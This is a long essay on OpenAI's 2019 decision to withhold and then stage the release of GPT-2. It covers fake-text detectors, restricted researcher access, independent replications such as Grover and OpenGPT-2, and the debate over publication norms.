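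A researcher building a detector needed many samples of the full model's writing, because the small model's samples were a poor guide to it. In one test by Solaiman and colleagues, a detector trained on the small model's output was 99.3% accurate on text from the small model but only 79.3% accurate on text from the full one. A detector trained on the full model's output scored 96.0% on the full model's text. An outsider with only the small model would therefore have built a detector that was much less accurate on the text OpenAI was worried about.

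OpenAI partly solved this in May 2019 by publishing a large collection of GPT-2's output. It included text from all four versions, including the withheld ones, generated both with and without limiting each word choice to the 40 most likely words. There were about 250,000 samples for each version and setting, or roughly two million in total. This was a clever compromise, because random passages are very useful for building a detector but of little use to a forger.

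The same experiments exposed a weakness in the compromise. A detector trained on text written with the 40-word limit did no better than guessing on text written without it. Researchers had also just invented nucleus sampling, in which the program picks from the most likely words, taking as many as it needs to cover, say, 90% of the probability. On text produced this way, detectors trained on the full model's output with the 40-word limit were right only 63% to 74% of the time. The May collection contained no such text. It let outsiders practise on only two settings, though a forger with the full model could choose any.

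Outsiders also could not write their own prompts for the larger models, fine-tune them or look inside them. For some questions this probably made little difference. OpenAI found no significant difference between the two largest versions in their biases about gender, race and religion, so from August anyone could study these biases with the smaller of the two. The versions did differ in how they handled other languages. When testers supplied a sentence in Bangla, the full model replied in Bangla or a related language more often, though still mostly in gibberish.

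Some people rejected the argument about defences entirely. Samwell, a researcher at a large academic laboratory, called it "motivated reasoning". He told Shevlane that nobody thinks giving everyone early nuclear technology would have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Although Alexis wanted to probe models himself, he saw the difficulty too. He said that releasing a model is a good way to find out whether people can misuse it, but if they can, "at that point, it's too late".

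### Who got access, and on what terms

OpenAI didn't deny that it was making research harder. Miles Brundage told Vincent in February that the company was "acutely aware" of the trade-off and was looking for ways to "alleviate" it, for example by inviting more people to test the model. He and his colleague Amanda Askell also mentioned a possible programme for vetted researchers and companies. In May OpenAI announced it was sharing the two largest versions with partners and invited others to apply through an online form.

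In August OpenAI named four American partners. Besides Cornell and Middlebury, they were the University of Oregon, which was designing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin, which was examining how well detectors worked after the model had been fine-tuned. All four projects were about risks and defences. OpenAI gave nobody the full model to improve on it or to check the paper's scores, so the programme did not help the people Zhang and Anandkumar had spoken for.

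Partners had to accept a strict contract, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise:

- They could use the model only for purposes that OpenAI had approved, and could not pass it on or use it commercially.
- They had to report on their progress every four weeks.
- They had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and needed written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.
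- Their liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

The right to refuse publication is the most troubling of these terms. OpenAI could use it only on safety grounds, which was a real concession, but the partners were studying whether GPT-2 was safe, and OpenAI had a stake in the answer. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers also co-wrote OpenAI's final report. This doesn't discredit their results, and the Cornell study made the full model look less alarming than OpenAI had first suggested. But sceptics couldn't get an independent check from them.

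The Cornell work also shows why outside checks are useful. In August OpenAI reported that the large version sometimes produced more credible articles than the full one. But the Cornell researchers had picked the best few articles from each batch, which hid differences among the weaker ones. When they tested a wider range of output, they found the full model generally better, and OpenAI corrected its report in November. The partners found the problem themselves, but until then hardly anyone else could have.

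Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, judged the programme more favourably in October 2019. It said OpenAI had minimised one fault of closed publication, its tendency to favour large research institutions over small ones, by sharing the model with trusted participants. That is too generous, because OpenAI had only four partners in a field where nearly 500 organisations had papers accepted at a single conference in 2020. The final report included detailed results from only two of the four.

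OpenAI admitted some of these faults. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that each agreement took extensive negotiation. They suggested that researchers might instead be vetted once and then use several models on the same terms, as some geneticists do with shared data. They also wrote that private sharing should not "excessively harm researchers with limited computing resources". Their reason for keeping the group small was that every additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely.

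### The research that access held up

Shevlane's interviews include two cases of people who wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get what they needed. Zellers and his colleagues applied to OpenAI's partnership programme. By Zellers's account, OpenAI offered them only a remote demonstration of the second- or third-largest version, without the weights or any way to change how the model chose its words. The offer was useless to them because they wanted to test a method of choosing words that would make the text harder to detect, as a capable adversary would.

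They built Grover instead. The project ran from April to late May, so the refusal added weeks of work and a good deal of computing but didn't stop the research. The refusal may even have improved the research, because they designed Grover specifically to write fake news, which made it a better model of the threat. Cohen and a fellow student at Brown also set out to study GPT-2, couldn't get it from OpenAI and made their own version. They wanted other researchers to have an open model to compare later ones with.

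Both teams had help with computing that most students lack. The people Anandkumar was worried about would have worked on something else instead of building a substitute, leaving no record of the projects they didn't start. The two documented cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody has estimated the total.

Other outside researchers worked without the full weights. A group that was not among OpenAI's partners built GLTR, a tool that highlights how predictable each word of a text is. It raised untrained readers' success at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. Another group fine-tuned only the smallest model to write convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon, a misuse OpenAI had warned about, and found that Grover could detect up to 97% of the Amazon ones.

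OpenAI's release of GPT-3 suggests that it could have given more academics access to GPT-2 without publishing the weights. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as an online service, so it no longer had to trust each university with a copy. Cameron told Shevlane that more than 15 universities were using GPT-3 through an academic programme, some for ten projects at once. But the researchers still couldn't examine the weights or the training data, and Hugging Face gave this as a reason for organising an open alternative.

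## Could withholding work if others could rebuild the model?

Rowan Zellers's team and the two students at Brown built their own models when they couldn't get what they needed from OpenAI. Critics had predicted such copies from the start and thought they made withholding GPT-2 pointless. OpenAI had explained its method in the technical paper, and its training text came from public web pages, so any group with enough money could copy the model within months. On this view, OpenAI was shutting out only people who couldn't pay for the computing, most of them honest researchers, and would hardly hinder a government that wanted to spread propaganda.

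### A month or two

Shevlane quotes an assistant professor at New York University who told a reporter that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results "within a month or two". Zachary Lipton had given the same estimate for a rival laboratory. Hugh Zhang wrote more generally in The Gradient that unless some outside force stops the research, others will independently repeat any dangerous discovery in "years, if not months". A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that limits on technology fail because people "just go around" them.

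OpenAI had largely conceded in February that others could rebuild GPT-2. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit who could copy it at first and allow time for discussion. In May it cited the "evolving replication landscape" as one reason for releasing the medium version, since many others could already train a model that good. OpenAI was therefore treating secrecy as less valuable as others caught up, so a copy would not by itself prove the company wrong. The better test is who was delayed and for how long.

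The objection also overlooks dishonest people without money, such as spammers and harassers, who may be able to download and run a model but not train one. OpenAI found people of roughly this kind on online forums when it looked for misuse. Withholding the weights could keep the model from them even if it did nothing to stop a government.

### Connor Leahy changes his mind

Leahy (2019), an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made the most public attempt to copy the model. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, one of two posts he published that day, he promised to release it on 1 July unless somebody showed him a convincing reason not to.

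Connor Leahy had never used a Transformer before, or TPUs, the Google machine-learning chips he trained his model on. He estimated that the project took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and cost him 600 to 800 euros. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". He wrote the rest, which read in the data and trained the model, and collected the text himself by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done.

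Google covered the most expensive part of Leahy's copy, the computing. He had joined a programme that lends computing to researchers, but the machines he got had too little memory. He had more or less given up when Google's staff emailed to ask how the machines were working for him. He told them he was trying to recreate GPT-2 and needed a far larger system, and they offered him one. The final training run took about a week. Leahy valued the computing at around $43,000, which is within Shevlane's range for the cost of a copy.

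OpenAI's caution was part of what attracted Leahy to the project. He assumed a big organisation was hoarding information out of greed, and he thought its warnings had made GPT-2 seem "magical" and "scary". He suspected this put off established researchers, but he thought of himself as a hacker, and it made the project more exciting to him.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and some of the GPT-2 researchers. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than the February post had, with examples from Russia's social media campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took this seriously but still planned to release his model.

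Leahy then spoke to Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Buck told him releasing this model would probably do little direct harm, but was more worried about the precedent. Laboratories would one day build far more dangerous systems, and they would need to be able to take their time without others rushing to undercut them. Leahy was persuaded at once. He didn't want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break such a norm, and on 13 June he announced in a post called "The Hacker Learns to Trust" that he would keep the model private.

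On the same day, Leahy admitted the model was much worse than he had thought. In *Addendum* he explained that he had made beginner's mistakes in measuring it and that his samples came from a version only about halfway through training. OpenAI helped him test it properly. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 was 43.79, against 18.67 for GPT-2, and on another standard test it was 202.29, against 36.51. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the small model anyone had been able to download since February.

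Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could, but the paper didn't give every setting. He also had to use a different method for adjusting the weights, because the usual one needed more memory than he had. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and could have done far better with another month and more money for data. The failure supports OpenAI's case a little, since the details it left out could evidently set an inexperienced copyist back a long way, but it also supports the critics, because a self-taught student had come close to a working copy during his vacation.

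Leahy's decision not to release his model after all is weak evidence that researchers can coordinate, because the model was worse than one already public, so he gave up very little by withholding it. He did argue that someone could save computing by building a better model from his, and that releasing it would undermine his message. But the evidence is also weak because he had announced his plan to release the model and asked for counterarguments, which gave OpenAI a chance to talk to him.

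### Grover and the case for arming the defenders

Zellers's team had published its own model in late May, a few days before Leahy's announcement. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described Grover, a fake news generator whose largest version matched GPT-2 in design and size, with 1.5 billion parameters. The team trained it for two weeks on 256 TPU cores, using 120 gigabytes of news articles.

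Grover's developers trained it on articles with separate labels for the website, date, authors, headline and body. A user could enter a newspaper's web address and an invented headline, and Grover would write an article to match. Critics had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist, and Grover largely removed that difficulty for news.

In one experiment, the researchers took articles from known propaganda sites and had Grover write new ones from the same headlines and other details. Paid readers rated how trustworthy each article seemed on a scale up to 3. The human-written propaganda averaged 2.19 and Grover's versions averaged 2.42. But for ordinary news, readers preferred the articles journalists had written.

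Zellers and colleagues then used Grover to argue for openness. They borrowed threat modelling from computer security, where defenders work out what an attacker could do before anyone does it. They trained several detectors on 5,000 articles written by Grover and unlimited real news. The best existing detector classified 73% of articles correctly, and a version of Grover adapted for the job classified 92% correctly.

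They traced the advantage to how such programs write. A generator that picks words at random will sometimes choose an unlikely one. It must then continue from text slightly unlike anything people write, so the oddities build up. Restricting it to likely words reduces this buildup but leaves a different pattern, which a good detector can also learn. The researchers concluded that strong generators should be public because they make the best detectors.

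The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentages make it seem. The rival detectors built on GPT-2 and BERT had at most 355 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the largest Grover, so Grover's advantage may be partly due to its size. OpenAI's later success with RoBERTa also showed that a good detector doesn't have to be a generator.

The argument is a stronger case for giving a dangerous model to researchers than for giving it to everybody. Shevlane asked Zellers whether handing the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world safer. Zellers agreed that it wouldn't, and said that in that scenario the guns should go to researchers, who could work on better defences.

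His own release policy was close to that. The team put the smaller generators, all the detectors and the training code online but kept back the larger generators. Zellers emailed the largest one to researchers who asked for it, after looking up their names on Google. He told Shevlane that he wasn't worried about the model himself, and had held it back because releasing it at once might "rub people the wrong way".

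Withholding the largest version of the University of Washington's *Grover* (2019) was not very secure, because any competent group could train its own with the team's code. Shevlane also wonders whether an attacker could have turned a public detector back into a generator, since the detector was adapted from the generator. The team wrote on the project's web page that strong detectors of disinformation would also be strong generators of it. They released the largest Grover to everyone in September 2019, by which time other large models were public.

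### The copy from Brown

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the students at Brown, had no experience of language modelling, but they used Grover's training code, which supplied much of what OpenAI had withheld. On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released the second-largest version of GPT-2, they put a model with 1.5 billion parameters online for anyone to download.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they rebuilt GPT-2. They gathered web pages through Reddit, as OpenAI and Leahy had, and removed pages that weren't in English, near-duplicates and very short documents. They changed Grover's code to predict ordinary text, like GPT-2, and kept most of its settings. They also published their dataset, OpenWebText, whereas OpenAI had released only part of WebText.

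The post put the cost of training at about $50,000, based on cloud computing prices, though Google had again lent the machines for free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project had used $500,000 worth of computing, but that most of it was wasted because the students trained ten models and the first turned out to be the best. He thought a patient person who trained only once, for more than a month, could have done it for under $10,000. The post's full title ended "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", but an early version gave the $500,000 figure, and a reader pointed out that anyone following the students' example would need that much money to spare.

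Gokaslan said Google lent out its TPU chips so that researchers would publish large models trained on them, because for a while such models were much easier to train on TPUs than on Nvidia's chips. He also said the head of the lending programme asked the students to release their model quietly, since Google didn't want headlines about giving away "dangerous compute". So OpenAI was trying to slow the spread of large language models while a much bigger company had a commercial reason to speed it up.

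The copy performed nearly as well as the original. Gokaslan and colleagues reported similar perplexities on most tests, and Shevlane describes the scores as generally slightly worse than the full model's but better than those of OpenAI's second-largest version. It was the first model roughly as good as the full GPT-2 that anybody could download.

The students wanted others to be able to use and improve the model, and they shared Zellers's view about detection. They also argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that if two beginners could copy it, an "overwhelming number" of others could too. They had emailed technical questions to some of the GPT-2 researchers and got no reply, but they did not contact the policy team. OpenAI apparently never made the case to them that it had made to Leahy.

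AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, lists the Brown copy as a demonstration that a skilled bad actor with enough computing could have done the same. That is true, and $50,000 is a small sum for a government. But the students had help from Google and code that wasn't public until late May. Few of the amateurs on OpenAI's list of potential abusers could have acquired either the skill or the computers.

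### Who held back, and why

When OpenAI released the large version on 20 August, it said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a copy of the full model, and OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy two days later. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL.

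These are the main models similar to GPT-2 that others announced in 2019. OpenAI did not name all the groups it had counted, so this list may not match its own.

| Who | Announced | Size of largest model | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May | not given | Promised to release nothing bigger until OpenAI did |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute (Grover) | May | 1.5 billion | Shared it with researchers, then released it in September |
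| Connor Leahy | June | 1.5 billion | Kept it private |
| Facebook and Harvard researchers | June | 1.4 billion | Did not release it |
| AI21 Labs | August | not given | Released only a 345-million version |
| Nvidia | August | 8.3 billion | Published the training code but not the weights |
| Brown University students | August | 1.5 billion | Released it |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | September | 1.6 billion | Released it |

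After the mockery in February, more groups held back than one might have expected, though few seem to have done so out of fear. AI21, an Israeli company, wrote that people were overstating the risk of fake news, and that it was following OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to publish a larger model after borrowing so much from OpenAI, which would probably release its own soon anyway. Cameron, Shevlane's senior source at OpenAI, believed that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Courtesy and caution about the press were enough for a few months, when these companies had little to lose by waiting. They would probably be less effective if a company had to give up a valuable product for years.

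Salesforce's researchers argued against waiting. They wrote that publishing CTRL would help others check their results and build defences, and that scientists' voluntary restraint was not an adequate way to govern misuse. Like Grover, CTRL was easier to steer than GPT-2. For example, a user could ask for text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. The team consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other organisations, but did not consult OpenAI's policy staff.

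Shevlane thinks the research field is badly suited to this kind of agreement. It is split among hundreds of organisations, and more than half the papers at one leading conference in 2020 came entirely from universities, which have little power to stop their staff from publishing. Because progress comes in small steps, most of what someone needs to copy a model has already been published. Researchers also build careers on papers about fashionable topics, so a claim that a model is dangerous gives them a new question to write about.

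A single release is enough to defeat the rest, since anyone can pass on a downloaded model. Suppose that eight groups have each built one, and that each independently has an 80% chance of holding it back. The chance that all eight do so is

$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

or about one in six. As the number of groups grows, the outcome depends more and more on whichever of them is least worried. Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse.

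Shevlane thinks companies are better placed than universities to withhold research because they review papers before publication and employ policy staff, lawyers and press officers who worry about the consequences. One doctoral student told him that a company can tell someone it pays $200,000 a year that following its norms is "the least you can do". But this power only helps if managers want to delay publication, and Salesforce's managers evidently didn't.

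In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them, but the guests didn't agree. OpenAI later wrote that talking to other groups about their copies of GPT-2 was awkward, because it meant discussing confidential systems and it was often unclear whom to contact.

### How much time the decision bought

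The Brown release came on 22 August, 189 days after the announcement on 14 February. OpenAI withheld the full model for another 75 days, until 5 November, but during that time anyone could get more or less the same model elsewhere.

Shevlane puts the delay at about four to seven months. The lower figure makes sense if Grover counts. Grover wrote better fake news than GPT-2, and from about the end of May a stranger who seemed credible could get it by email. The higher figure fits the release of CTRL in September.

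These figures all apply to someone who had to download a finished model. A group able to train its own had a shorter wait. The Grover project ran from April to late May, so the professor's "month or two" was about right for an expert team with free computing, though Leahy's result suggests it was optimistic for one person working alone. A well-funded propaganda unit that started in February could probably have had something comparable by late spring. The futility objection applies most strongly to such a group, and least to the much larger number of people who would only have used somebody else's model.

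OpenAI's own choices shortened the delay before others tried to rebuild the model. Its secrecy helped provoke Leahy's attempt, and the Brown students copied the model partly because they couldn't get it. The company could have extended the delay by publishing less of its method and code, but that would have done more of the harm to research that its critics complained about.

Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the copies also contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the full model. In a later comment to a US government agency about open model weights, OpenAI said it had felt confident releasing the model because it had not observed significant misuse. Both explanations can be true, since the case for secrecy gets weaker when nobody seems to be abusing the smaller versions and a near-equivalent of the largest is already online.

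Computing has since become so cheap that OpenAI could not have kept GPT-2 scarce. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in a day for $672 (3DTested, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a cheaper copy from the same year, but only of the smallest version. In 2019 the full model was large enough to slow students down, but not to stop them once Google offered to pay. GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers the following year, took at least ten times as much computing to train, which gave the company a much better chance of staying ahead of anyone trying to copy it.

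## Who welcomed the decision, and on what grounds?

Some people expected others to copy GPT-2 quickly and still thought OpenAI was right to withhold it. Eric Zelikman, the Stanford student who answered Hugh Zhang in The Gradient, predicted that a copy would probably be online within a few months. He also worried that the large companies and governments with the most to gain from such a model could most easily build their own. But his main reasons for supporting OpenAI concerned researchers' habits and the law, and those reasons would still apply if someone copied the model.

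### Practising on an easy case

Zelikman called GPT-2 a "good toy example" because releasing it would have real but limited consequences. He wanted researchers to argue over a case like this so that they would have expectations and guidelines ready for harder ones. He had always leaned towards releasing models, but GPT-2 had made him question that instinct.

OpenAI's staff reasoned similarly. One, who had helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" about publication norms and that it is harder "to actually do something about it". Buck, the researcher who persuaded Connor Leahy to keep his copy private, also cared more about publication norms than about the model. By August, OpenAI could list DeepMind among the laboratories that had publicly discussed GPT-2 and the need for suitable publication norms.

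The argument for withholding GPT-2 as a rehearsal is stronger if the model was harmless, because a mistake would then have little effect on the public. But researchers who wanted the full model still had to wait for it, and people who are warned about a harmless program may ignore the next warning. EFF warned in February that vague alarms were risky, and that OpenAI had weighed only the risks of releasing the model.

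Zelikman came close to conceding part of the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he wrote that he would probably have preferred a delay of a fixed number of months if he believed lawmakers and researchers would use the time. He didn't, and thought a flat refusal would have "much greater pathos". On this view, the drama that many researchers objected to was useful.

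He wanted the controversy to lead to laws, because he thought that if something was profitable and legal, some organisation would eventually do it. He hoped governments would agree on how companies and states may use AI to influence the public, and would hold companies accountable for releasing harmful AI negligently or maliciously. He also suggested a role for institutional review boards, the committees that protect human subjects of research.

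Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's announcement, later had doubts about basing laws on forecasts. In the 2024 essay that Willison quotes, he called it "a big problem" to justify present policy with imagined future risks, and warned that governments rarely give up power. He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI's abilities and effects more systematically. His warning is a stronger objection to Zelikman's laws than to OpenAI's experiment, which the company could end at any time.

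Ryan Lowe, the McGill doctoral student, was less sure than Zelikman about GPT-2 itself. When asked whether the model deserved this much caution, he answered, "It's hard to say". He was sure only that the field needed somewhere better than Twitter to discuss the question. OpenAI had invited comments by email, but Lowe thought the discussion should be public. He proposed a workshop alongside one of the big conferences and a "safety checklist" for researchers to go through before releasing their work, like the one they already had for reproducibility.

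Lowe also explained why many of his colleagues would find this silly. People who build AI systems see small improvements and constant failures, so misuse seems remote to them. But courts, banks and employers were already using machine learning in sentencing, lending and hiring, and researchers had exposed the biases of those systems only years after they came into use. He feared that anyone who worried about such effects would "constantly be playing catch-up".

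Others soon tried both of his ideas. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, writing for the Partnership on AI, describe its March dinner with OpenAI, where guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company and considered whether to publish a piece of research. The Partnership also drew up questions for researchers to ask themselves before a release, including why they might regret publishing in a year's time and how their work might have changed society in 20 years.

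Salesforce's researchers used these questions before they released CTRL. Shevlane found that they answered the questions privately with the company's ethics team, sent the Partnership a summary of their conclusions, and published none of the answers. When he asked to see the answers, the researchers told him they were confidential. The Partnership's staff did not recommend releasing the model, since they did not see such advice as their job. A checklist like this may well make people think harder, but outsiders can't judge the reasoning without seeing the answers.

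### A group of hackers and a law professor

AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, supported OpenAI's decision. It wrote in a blog post, quoted by the programming news site Packt Hub, that the model seemed to have dangerous capabilities and "should be held back for a proper review". The group knew targeted phishing well and thought GPT-2 could be used for it. In 2016, the data scientists John Seymour and Philip Tully had introduced a neural network that learned to write phishing tweets aimed at particular people.

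Like Zelikman, AI Village feared a flood of fake comments like those on net neutrality, but with wording too varied to detect. It also described bots that spread human-written lies by logging in, liking a post and logging off at once, which people rarely do. This example is more reassuring, because a bot that posts GPT-2's text still has to log in, and its timing may reveal that it is a bot even if the text is convincing.

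The group's support came with a condition. It wrote that people should lock up truly dangerous AI, "But after we verify that it's a threat and scope out that threat". OpenAI had verified very little by February 2019. AI Village was therefore endorsing a pause for testing, and the same reasoning would have required OpenAI to release the model if the tests found nothing serious. (Packt Hub also credits the group with four recommendations that Howard quotes, almost word for word, from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.)

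Crootof (2019) made the fullest legal case for restraint in October, in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the Lawfare article that also praised OpenAI's partnership programme. She thought the decision had started a much-needed conversation, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. She found that few of the many new ethical guidelines for AI acknowledged that researchers might sometimes need to limit a release. The three exceptions she named were a document from a European Union expert group, OpenAI's Charter, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which OpenAI's staff had helped write.

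Rebecca Crootof's main point was that a laboratory can't undo a release. This seems to favour secrecy, since nobody can predict every misuse. But she recognised that every advance in AI has unknown uses, so a laboratory that withheld all work with unpredictable uses would publish nothing, and the public would lose the benefits.

Crootof therefore wanted researchers to consider who might be harmed, how badly and how soon, whether the harm would last, whether anyone could limit or reverse it, whether the victims would learn of it, and what benefits would be lost if the work stayed private. OpenAI had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias, and she added accidents and slow changes to society, such as a weakening of nuclear deterrence. She left open who should weigh these factors, but suggested that different bodies might need to assess different kinds of harm.

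She also addressed the suspicion that laboratories would use safety as a pretext. She argued that a laboratory can keep a model private and still be open about what the model does and why it is being withheld, so that others can criticise reasons that "don't pass the laugh test". GPT-2 complicates this argument because OpenAI did publish its reasons, and many researchers ridiculed them, but they couldn't check whether they were right to do so without the full model.

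Crootof had commented on a draft of OpenAI's February post, and she thanks Clark and Miles Brundage in her article for conversations that informed it. Her arguments don't depend on these connections, but the connections make her article weaker evidence of how independent lawyers saw the decision.

### People who agreed with half of it

Many of the people who wrote at length about GPT-2 neither fully supported nor fully opposed the decision. Zhang, the best-known advocate of release, wrote in The Gradient that OpenAI was right to raise the question of misuse but shouldn't have treated it as a reason to withhold the model.

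Jeremy Howard wrote the case for release partly because Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI employee, had asked on Twitter whether anyone had seen a compelling one. He first estimated what it would cost to replicate GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the original GPT on eight graphics chips for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 chips for a month. Amazon rented out eight-chip servers for $7.34 an hour, so the total would be about $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error.

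He concluded from this that withholding the model would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. But it would also keep the model from small organisations, while the foreign government he feared most could easily pay. He thought the only practical defence against such a government was to use the same tools to detect and counter its propaganda. He expected a large community to do this better than a few laboratories, much as volunteers had built Wikipedia. He took no position on whether OpenAI should release the model, writing, "Frankly, I don't know."

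Opinion inside OpenAI was mixed too. Zelikman quotes Nick Cammarata, who worked there on understanding how neural networks reach their results. Cammarata was sad about the "tinkerers" who could have built applications or companies on GPT-2, though he thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far. He had noticed that colleagues who first favoured release tended to soften after thinking through the risks.

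### Was it like reporting a security flaw?

Howard's uncertainty came partly from a comparison with computer security, which OpenAI had invited by calling its release of the small model an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Under this practice, a researcher privately tells a company about a flaw in its product, then waits to publish the details until users can install a fix or an agreed deadline has passed. The deadline gives the company a reason to act quickly, and publishing the details lets other programmers learn from them.

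Howard thought that releasing GPT-2 without warning would have been like a zero-day, the security term for a flaw that attackers learn of before defenders have had any time to prepare. He was reluctant to make such releases acceptable in AI.

EFF entirely rejected the comparison to responsible disclosure. It wrote that responsible disclosure always ends in publication, whereas OpenAI had announced no date or plan for publishing the full model. It also argued that there was no vendor to notify. The weakness was people's readiness to believe what they read, so society would have to fix it, and could hardly do so without knowing about the problem. EFF added that any period of secrecy would increase the danger, because powerful institutions would rebuild the model in the meantime. It concluded that OpenAI was borrowing a respected term to justify withholding research.

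EFF was right about the vendor and the date. Its complaint about public ignorance is weaker, because OpenAI had announced what GPT-2 could do and withheld only the means of doing it. OpenAI acted more like a security researcher who announces a flaw immediately but withholds the exploit, the program that takes advantage of it. That can be sensible, but it differs from responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the public last.

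OpenAI's later policy of staged release partly met the objection. From May 2019 the company planned to publish the full model eventually, although outsiders still didn't know when. It could also better explain why it was waiting. Shevlane connects staged release with a problem the scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, that people learn how a technology affects society only once it has spread too far to recall. By releasing a small version first and watching what happens, a laboratory tries to learn about those effects before the technology spreads that far.

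OpenAI's experience with CLIP, a program that matches images with captions, suggests that this can work. The company released CLIP in stages in 2021 and had worried mainly about uses such as surveillance. Robin, the member of its policy team, told Shevlane that the staff had thought much less about people using CLIP to steer image generators, which soon became popular. OpenAI learned about this use by releasing CLIP, so the example supports staged release more than withholding.

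Even with staged release, there was no vendor who could protect every reader, as a browser company can by sending a patch to all its users. The nearest thing to a patch was software for detecting GPT-2's text, which protects nobody until websites install it. Rowan Zellers, whose team built a detector, admitted to Shevlane that platforms would have to adopt such tools and that the public would have to want to tell real news from fake.

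Monarch (2019), in *Should I Open-Source My Model?*, recommended another idea from computer security that suits GPT-2 better, which is to assume that any protection can be broken and ask whether breaking it would take an attacker more resources than it would yield. Robert Monarch, who then went by Robert Munro, had worked on language technology in disaster relief. He suggested that OpenAI could have said openly that withholding the model would stop most lone trolls but not a large, perhaps state-backed group of scientists. OpenAI had hinted at this when it said that its approach would initially limit who could copy the model. If it had said so in Monarch's terms, critics could have tested a specific claim.

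OpenAI and Lowe also compared AI with biotechnology, and Crootof recommended learning from the life sciences, cryptography and nuclear research. Biology is the better comparison in one respect, because a scientist who discovers how to make a germ more dangerous often has no vendor to warn or patch to wait for, and may have to decide whether to publish the method at all.

But the comparison with biology makes GPT-2 look far more dangerous than it was, since by Zhang's distinction a germ is destructive, while fake text is only deceptive. Governments can also restrict the laboratory and materials that someone needs to use a biological recipe, whereas a person who downloads a model needs only a computer. Withholding the weights therefore matters more in AI than withholding a paper does in biology, but only for a model that could do comparable harm.

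Biology also offers a warning about who should decide how to handle risky research. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Shevlane cites the scholar Benjamin Hurlbut, who argues that they defined the danger as something to contain within the laboratory, which let them make the decisions themselves and exclude ecologists and the public. Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute may have made the same mistake. OpenAI chose which experts to consult, and many academics thought the risk was a technical question for people with their expertise.

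### Why policy researchers were kinder than engineers

CSET reported that the reaction in AI policy circles was largely positive, with researchers there appreciating the attempt to develop norms "even if this particular work was not especially risky". It also reported that many machine learning researchers were critical, complaining of hype and damage to openness. Someone in either group could think GPT-2 fairly harmless, so much of the disagreement was not about the model itself.

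Policy specialists tended to welcome the decision more than machine learning researchers did, though nobody seems to have polled either group. An article from CSET, a policy centre, called the discussion a step in the right direction. But EFF, which also works on policy, opposed the decision, while Lowe and Zelikman, who did machine learning research, were sympathetic. Packt Hub wrote that "many machine learning researchers" supported OpenAI for putting safety first.

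Withholding GPT-2 gave policy researchers a real case to study after years of discussing hypothetical ones, and they lost nothing by it. Some of them were also thinking about much more powerful systems, so it mattered little to them whether GPT-2 could fool anyone. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, lost a model they wanted to use and the custom of open release, on which their careers depended.

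Shevlane found that people disagreed more deeply about how science relates to society. OpenAI's decision implied that research can harm society directly, that researchers can influence the harm by choosing what to release and when, and that they should warn the public and then watch how people use their work. He identified four other views that critics used to argue against the decision.

Some researchers saw themselves as producers of knowledge, which they took to be good for society almost by definition. Shevlane asked Heydan, the most senior researcher at a large company laboratory, what he would do if he trained a model that would harm the world on balance. Heydan couldn't think of such a case, because he saw knowledge as "in the end, I think, a net positive". Shevlane replies that a trained model is also a machine. Its makers usually can't explain what its millions of numbers mean, and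 other people can use it without understanding how it works. Another researcher laughed and said "in principle, all of it, probably" when Shevlane asked how much of AI research could be relevant to surveillance.

Others thought society determines a technology's effects and scientists have little say. A professor whom Shevlane calls Noel said even a pen can be used to stab someone in the eye. Frankie, a researcher in the United States, called misuse "a policy problem" that only people outside research could stop. Elliot, a doctoral student in Canada, expected his work to be "pretty harmful" but carried on because someone else would do it if he didn't.

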